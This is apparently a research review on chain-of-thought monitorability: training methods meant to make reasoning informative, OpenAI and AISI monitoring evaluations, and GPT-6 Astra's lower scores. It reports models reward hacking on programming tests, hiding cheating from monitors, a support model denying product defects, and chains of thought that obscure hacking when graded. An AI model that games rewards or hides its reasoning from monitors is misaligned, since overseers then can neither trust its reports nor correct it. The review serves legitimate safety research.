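False alarms also increased. In the comparison task, a correct reward favoured scoring the two responses equally, and under the inferred description, the model was to aim for a tie "regardless of response quality". A model trained with this description repeated the idea, and the monitor flagged the model even though it was behaving correctly.

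If the inferred description is accurate, a developer could use it to repair the reward instead of training the model to recite it. The training would be most useful when the developer can't repair the reward or needs to know which individual responses exploit it. The method may also partly replace a hidden habit with a stated plan instead of revealing the habit, because a model that reads "favour Gemini" and complies is following an instruction.

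### Blocking routes around the reasoning

Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how the model learns from it. Normally, every part of the text can contribute to an update, so training can strengthen a direct route from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the chain of thought. Their methods weaken that route. In the most successful, CoT Gradient, the model processes the text as usual, but only the computations at positions in the chain of thought directly change its parameters.

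They first tested this on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. A small Gemma model trained in the ordinary way learned to follow the guess, even when it was wrong, and seldom mentioned it. With any of the four new methods, the chain contained the guess much more often. This is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model that adopts the guess may write the number down as its own result. The researchers also changed the number in the chain and the number in the prompt separately. After ordinary training, the answer depended increasingly on the number in the prompt. After CoT Gradient and two of the other methods, it depended at least about as much on the number in the chain as on the one in the prompt.

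In a second experiment, Gemma models repaired faulty programs and got a reward for passing tests they could see. Under every method, the models soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones, because they had learned to write a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Ordinary training almost never produced a chain of thought that revealed this trick. CoT Gradient and two of the other methods produced one much more often, but the models kept cheating. The fourth method, which blocked only the learning signal between answer and prompt, did no better than ordinary training.

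In the last test, the researchers checked whether CoT Gradient reduced accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, and CoT Gradient matched the accuracy of normal training throughout. When they then added wrong hints, both versions of the model followed them about equally often. The normally trained model became less likely to acknowledge the hints as training went on, but the CoT Gradient model did not. The effect therefore extended to a kind of influence that was absent from the training data.

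### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. For each prompt, the model makes n attempts, each with its own chain and output. The reward for attempt i is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{(p_{i1}+p_{i2}+\dots+p_{in})/n}$$

where p_ik is the probability that the model gives to output i after chain k, and L_i is the length of output i in tokens. The reward is high if the output is likely after its own chain and unlikely after the others.

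Suppose there are four chains and the output is one token. If that token has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after each of the others, the average is 0.35, and the reward is log(0.8/0.35), or about 0.83. If it has a probability of 0.8 after all four, the reward is zero, because the chain doesn't help predict the token any better than the prompt alone.

Two additions are meant to prevent bad solutions. The first caps the reward within each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative chains. The second penalizes the model if a given chain starts to lead to different outputs than it did before training. Without this penalty, the model could invent a private code, such as beginning with "First" when it is about to answer A and "Next" when it is about to answer B.

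The method uses no correct answers, no labels for bad behaviour and no feedback from a monitor. In the hardest test, the researchers started with a Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. These are the results before and after further training:

| Further training | Programs that cheated | Correct programs | Cheating that the monitor caught | False alarms |
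|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Informative reasoning, with the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Informative reasoning, without the penalty | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Longer reasoning | 64.4% | 26.5% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

With the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of programs to about 17%. Most of the improvement came from a change in the model's behaviour. It began to write chains of thought that its earlier version would also have turned into correct programs. Anwar and colleagues call this replacement. They distinguish it from revelation, in which the model behaves as before but its chain of thought describes what it is doing. The objective does not favour replacement over revelation, or the reverse.

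The results were similar for a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects. The share of relevant conversations in which it denied the defect fell from 55.6% to 24.5%. A monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, up from 39.5% of denials before.

The researchers also applied the training to a model whose reasoning they had deliberately shortened. On graduate-level science questions, it recovered 56% of the lost monitorability and kept 80% of the reduction in length. It preserved or improved accuracy on benchmarks of general knowledge and competition mathematics. A plain reward for longer reasoning did about as well in this setting, but not in the others.

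Training that made the reasoning more informative did not always make it more influential. After the training, cutting the chain short had a larger effect on the outcome in the programming and customer-support tasks, but not on three benchmarks of harmful requests. On those benchmarks, monitors still became better at predicting from partial chains whether the answer would be safe, and the chains less often announced a plan to comply with a harmful request that the answer then did not carry out.

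A more basic limitation is that the objective rewards reasoning for predicting the output, whether or not it explains why the model produced that output. The loan model's argument that an applicant faced "a risk of financial strain" strongly predicted rejection, so it could earn a high reward while hiding the role of nationality. CoT Gradient has a similar weakness, because nationality already affected the decision mostly through the written argument. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026), an earlier paper by Anwar, Bakker and others, proves that a monitor can work only if the chain carries some information about the output, but that this information does not guarantee success.

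### Rewarding agreement between reasoning and answer

A simpler reward checks whether the chain of thought and the answer reach the same conclusion. Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, tried it on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. They call this agreement faithfulness but point out that it is weaker than faithfulness as Jacovi and Goldberg define it.

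With an outcome reward, accuracy rose during training, but agreement between the model's chain of thought and its answer generally fell. The model increasingly gave correct answers after reasoning that supported a different answer. Adding geometry problems, where correct answers often depend on explicit reasoning, did not prevent this.

The researchers also tried to make the model harder to mislead. In 40% of cases, they added a caption to the image or wrote the first words of the model's reasoning. Half of these additions were right and half were wrong, so the model had to check them against the image. The model became much better at ignoring wrong captions, but agreement between its reasoning and its answers still declined.

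They then rewarded the model only when its answer was correct and its reasoning supported that answer. This helped preserve agreement between the reasoning and the answer. But when they combined the new reward with the added captions and openings, the model tended to end up following the helpful ones instead of learning to tell them from the misleading ones.

The reward encourages this shortcut. If the opening words are right, the model can easily continue from them to a consistent chain and a correct answer. If they are wrong, switching to the right answer no longer earns a reward, because the chain still contradicts it. The model has to notice the mistake and correct it in writing, which it may rarely do at first. Most of the reward therefore comes from cases where the model follows the opening words and they are right. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the base model must already be able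 to tell good cues from bad ones, which resembles the finding that reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. They also saw large differences between runs, sometimes larger than the effect of changing the training data.

The two methods called FaithRL reward something different again, which is fidelity to the available evidence.

### Should developers reward the chain of thought at all?

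Penalizing unwelcome thoughts can remove them from the chain of thought without changing the behaviour. Some researchers therefore advise developers not to reward or penalize the chain at all. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives two reasons to expect unrewarded reasoning to be informative. First, nothing the model writes there is punished, so training gives it no incentive to hide anything. Second, training on results selects for chains that help the model reach a good answer.

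The second reason applies only where writing out the steps helps, and on many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles it didn't. The first applies more widely, and it leads to the argument that developers who reward candour in effect lose it as a test of the model. If nobody has trained a model to sound candid, a developer can learn something about the model from a candid chain of thought. After training has rewarded candour, the same chain might only show that the model has learned what candour looks like.

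Those who want to train the chain of thought reply that it will change whether or not developers reward it. Drori, Marks and colleagues identified two ways that rewarding only the output can make reasoning less transparent, in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2025). A model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. And since the output depends on the text before it, safe-looking reasoning may make a safe-looking output more likely, and training then reinforces both. Yan and Hewitt's flawed rewards also applied only to the output, and the monitor still missed most of the exploitation. On this view, developers who leave the chain alone are accepting whatever changes the other rewards cause.

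A second reply is that not all pressure on the chain gives the model a reason to hide something. Anwar and colleagues train without a monitor, so their reward gives the model no particular monitor to evade or thought to avoid. The reward goes up when the chain reveals more about the output, even if the output is bad. Jia and colleagues add no reward to the chain. According to Yan and Hewitt's summary, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can become obscure when a reward on the chain conflicts with the reward on the output. For example, rewarding a model for cheating but penalizing it for mentioning the cheating would create this conflict, while rewarding it for mentioning the cheating would not.

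This distinction seems right, and it explains why penalties for bad thoughts are riskier than the methods described here. But it doesn't fully answer the argument about evidence. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can guarantee that a model loses the ability to conceal its reasoning selectively. On the science questions, they found no meaningful increase in the model's ability to control what its chain of thought contains, after accounting for length. They say further work must test whether the gains survive continued training and deliberate attempts at evasion.

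Developers could preserve some of the evidence by rewarding one measure and keeping others out of training. For example, they might reward informative reasoning, then test the model by changing details of the question that are decisive according to its explanation. The second measure would not necessarily improve, since Sun and colleagues found that training on one test of faithfulness improved the score on another in only about two thirds of comparisons.

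A demanding version of this experiment would start with a model that has secretly learned to decide loans by nationality. The model could earn the reward with informative reasoning that doesn't reveal this rule. If it still admitted the rule on the held-out test, the admission would be hard to explain as a by-product of the reward.

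## What has been found in the leading companies' models?

The reasoning written by the leading companies' models usually reveals a good deal about their behaviour, but that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reveals less than its predecessor's. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much reinforcement learning contributed to the decline. The company had found no material decline in how much the reasoning revealed during two earlier training runs, and newer models also differ from older ones in pretraining and design.

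Most of the experiments described so far used models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, which researchers could train and alter themselves. The leading companies keep most of their training secret and, for many of their models, don't show outsiders the full chain of thought. Evidence about these models therefore comes mainly from the companies and from government testers with early access. Most of this evidence concerns monitorability rather than faithfulness, with a few exceptions such as Anthropic's 2025 tests with hints.

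### OpenAI's tests

In *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI assembled 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. A second model, usually GPT-5 Thinking, read what the tested model had written and tried to identify something the researchers could verify independently. They scored the second model with g-mean squared, which multiplies its true positive rate by its true negative rate.

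Some evaluations add a hint or a patient's opinion to the question, and the monitor has to detect whether the addition influenced the answer. The researchers tell the monitor that the addition was present even when it wasn't, so the monitor can detect the influence only from the response. Other evaluations use programming tasks that can't be done honestly, so passing the tests requires cheating.

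A third kind uses maths and physics problems that can be solved in only a few ways. One easily monitored response names the Chinese remainder theorem. Another seems to use the theorem without naming it, but the text is too confusing for a reader to be sure.

Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor. A monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only the model's actions and final answer, so the chains contained information that the rest of the output lacked. The main exception was a test of whether the reasoning reveals that a model is trying to please the user, on which scores were very low. OpenAI's models tended to score higher than the three outside models, but OpenAI chose the tests and the monitor, and could include only models that disclose their full chains.

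The researchers also asked the tested model a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint in a meaningful way. This helped the monitor more when it could read the chain of thought the model wrote before replying than when it could read only the reply. OpenAI concludes that the models were not forthcoming in their answers to the user. The result is preliminary and covers only a few kinds of question, but it suggests that the explanation a user receives afterward may be less informative than the reasoning behind it.

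### Why a good score does not establish faithfulness

A faithful chain of thought can get a low monitorability score. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a faithful account in French for a monitor that can't read French.

A chain of thought can also score well even if it didn't produce the answer. In the maths evaluations, the monitor checks correct responses for a valid route to the solution, so a model that had memorised the answer in pretraining and then wrote out the textbook proof would pass. Ruling this out requires a test that cuts or alters the chain, such as causal importance of reasoning (CIR).

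Each evaluation also tests only one property, so a chain of thought can do well on it and still leave out something else, as the loan model's chain left out nationality. The results therefore show that leading models' chains of thought are useful evidence about particular behaviours, but not that they describe how the models reach their answers.

### More reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

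OpenAI measured monitorability during two of its frontier reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. Xiong and colleagues saw a similar early rise in much smaller models, so the pattern may not depend on model size.

OpenAI had reasons to expect a decline. Length limits encourage a model to write less, rewards on the output can indirectly shape the reasoning, and long training might cause random drift. None of these caused a visible decline in the two runs, though OpenAI cautions that they still might in much larger runs. An average over many tests could also hide a decline in one of them.

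Reasoning length made a clearer difference. The same model was generally easier to monitor when OpenAI set it to reason for longer. Monitors also benefited more from extra thinking time when they could read the model's reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning contained information that a quick reading missed.

The researchers then trained models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, and gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and programming tasks. A small model that reasoned at length could roughly match a large model that reasoned briefly. The small model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power to run. OpenAI expected this because a larger model does more computation for every token it writes, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing in the text. The company trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one departed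 noticeably from the trend, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

In April 2026, Guan and colleagues released most of the datasets and the code for the score, so other researchers can run many of the same tests on models whose chains of thought they can read.

### Lower scores for GPT-6 Astra

Nine months after the reassuring results, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate monitorability tests for ordinary and adversarial conditions. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the card describes a "substantial decrease" compared with previous models. With the full context available, Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's at most output lengths.

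Shorter reasoning is usually harder to monitor, but length alone doesn't seem to explain Astra's lower average score, because Astra also scored below Sol on outputs of the same length. Astra's text therefore seems less informative to a monitor than the same amount of Sol's.

In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in text that seems unrelated. Much of its evidence about the risks comes from adversarial tests, which are less informative about ordinary use.

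OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Less misbehaviour shouldn't automatically lower Astra's monitorability score, because g-mean squared doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, but having fewer cases makes the score less precise. If the people or models raising the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, less informative reasoning could also account for some of the drop in flags.

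### Harder problems without written steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) defines monitorability as the extent to which monitors can catch a system. This definition covers a model's actions as well as its written reasoning, so only some of AISI's results concern the reasoning.

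One of those results came from maths problems that models had to solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the report, Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The models tested before it could solve only problems estimated to take up to about 6 minutes.

Astra's result matters to the hope that hard problems will force a model to write out its reasoning, as the longer box-swapping problems did with Xin's much smaller models. It suggests that the difficulty at which writing becomes necessary can rise a lot from one generation of models to the next. It doesn't show that Astra leaves steps out when it has room to write them. But a reader can no longer assume that the model needed written steps to solve a 40-minute problem, and so can't conclude on that basis that its answer depended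 on them.

The testers also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The Institute says the finding applies only to tests with explicit instructions, and it gives no figures for how often models do this in normal use. It still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

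### Two stand-ins for monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published on 10 November, looked for the causes of such changes. It used two proxies, or stand-ins, for monitorability:

- No-CoT capability is how well a model reasons without a chain of thought.
- CoT controllability is how well a model can control what its chain of thought contains.

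A rise in either no-CoT capability or controllability is a bad sign for monitorability. No-CoT capability improved with some changes to the models' architecture and when the pretrained model had lower perplexity, meaning that it was better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could each increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

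The finding about reinforcement learning reverses an earlier one. In March 2026, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, OpenAI measured how often models followed harmless instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters. The 13 models it tested complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had cut the rate to less than a tenth of what it was in a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo-3.

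The two results are compatible if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training on mathematics problems gives a model no practice in following instructions about style, whereas a company's full training programme probably includes plenty of instruction following. Capability doesn't explain all the differences between companies' models, either. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, notes that even Google's weaker Gemini models have more control over their chains of thought than OpenAI's models do.

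OpenAI calls the two measures "imperfect proxies". Both test what a model can do, while monitorability depends on what it actually writes. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out every step. In its March study, OpenAI acknowledged that following an instruction about style is only a substitute for the case that matters, where a model has its own motive to obscure its reasoning. It also noted that models control some features of their text better than others, so the score depends on which instructions are used.

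Controllability, used as a proxy for monitorability, might even move in the wrong direction. Xiong and colleagues found that training on instruction following improved monitorability more than any other single kind of data. Such training could plausibly also make a model better at following instructions about its chain of thought. Controllability would then rise, which would seem like a bad sign, even though the chains of thought had become more informative. Measuring controllability and monitorability in the same models would show how often this happens.

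### Why the decline may have other causes

Astra differs from Sol in its reinforcement learning, and OpenAI says it also changed the pretraining data. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that better pretraining consistently increases what models can do without written reasoning. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that can run the same layers several times before producing each token. That would let Astra do more computation between written words, regardless of its reinforcement learning.

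Invented scores for two models show how misleading a comparison of finished models can be:

| Model | Monitorability when reinforcement learning starts | Monitorability when it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Newer | 0.45 | 0.50 |

In this example, reinforcement learning raised monitorability by 0.05 both times, and the fall of 0.15 between the finished models came from something earlier. Someone who saw only the finished models might blame reinforcement learning, since the newer model probably had more of it.

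The causes could be the other way round. The two runs in *Monitoring Monitorability* preceded Astra's release, and OpenAI had warned that larger runs might do harm. Scores from successive points in Astra's own training would be much better evidence than a comparison with Sol.

### Chains of thought graded by accident

OpenAI has a policy against grading the chains of thought of its frontier models, but it disclosed that it had accidentally graded those of some models during reinforcement learning. It investigated and concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have substantially affected monitorability.

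Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* largely accepts this conclusion. The reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the accident would otherwise have raised about deploying the models. OpenAI's tests can detect at least some damage of this kind, since they flagged models that Guan and colleagues had deliberately trained with rewards based on their chains of thought, but a small effect would be harder to rule out.

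Google graded a model's chain of thought along with its output in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Cheng quotes the results from the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26% during training, while words related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

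Google also had a comparison that the studies of finished models lack. In a similar run, Google hid the chain of thought from the grader, and the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end of training as at the beginning. The model in the first run therefore likely stopped mentioning hacking because its chain of thought was graded. Drori and colleagues had warned that rewards on the output can spill over into the reasoning, but this result suggests that they don't always do so.
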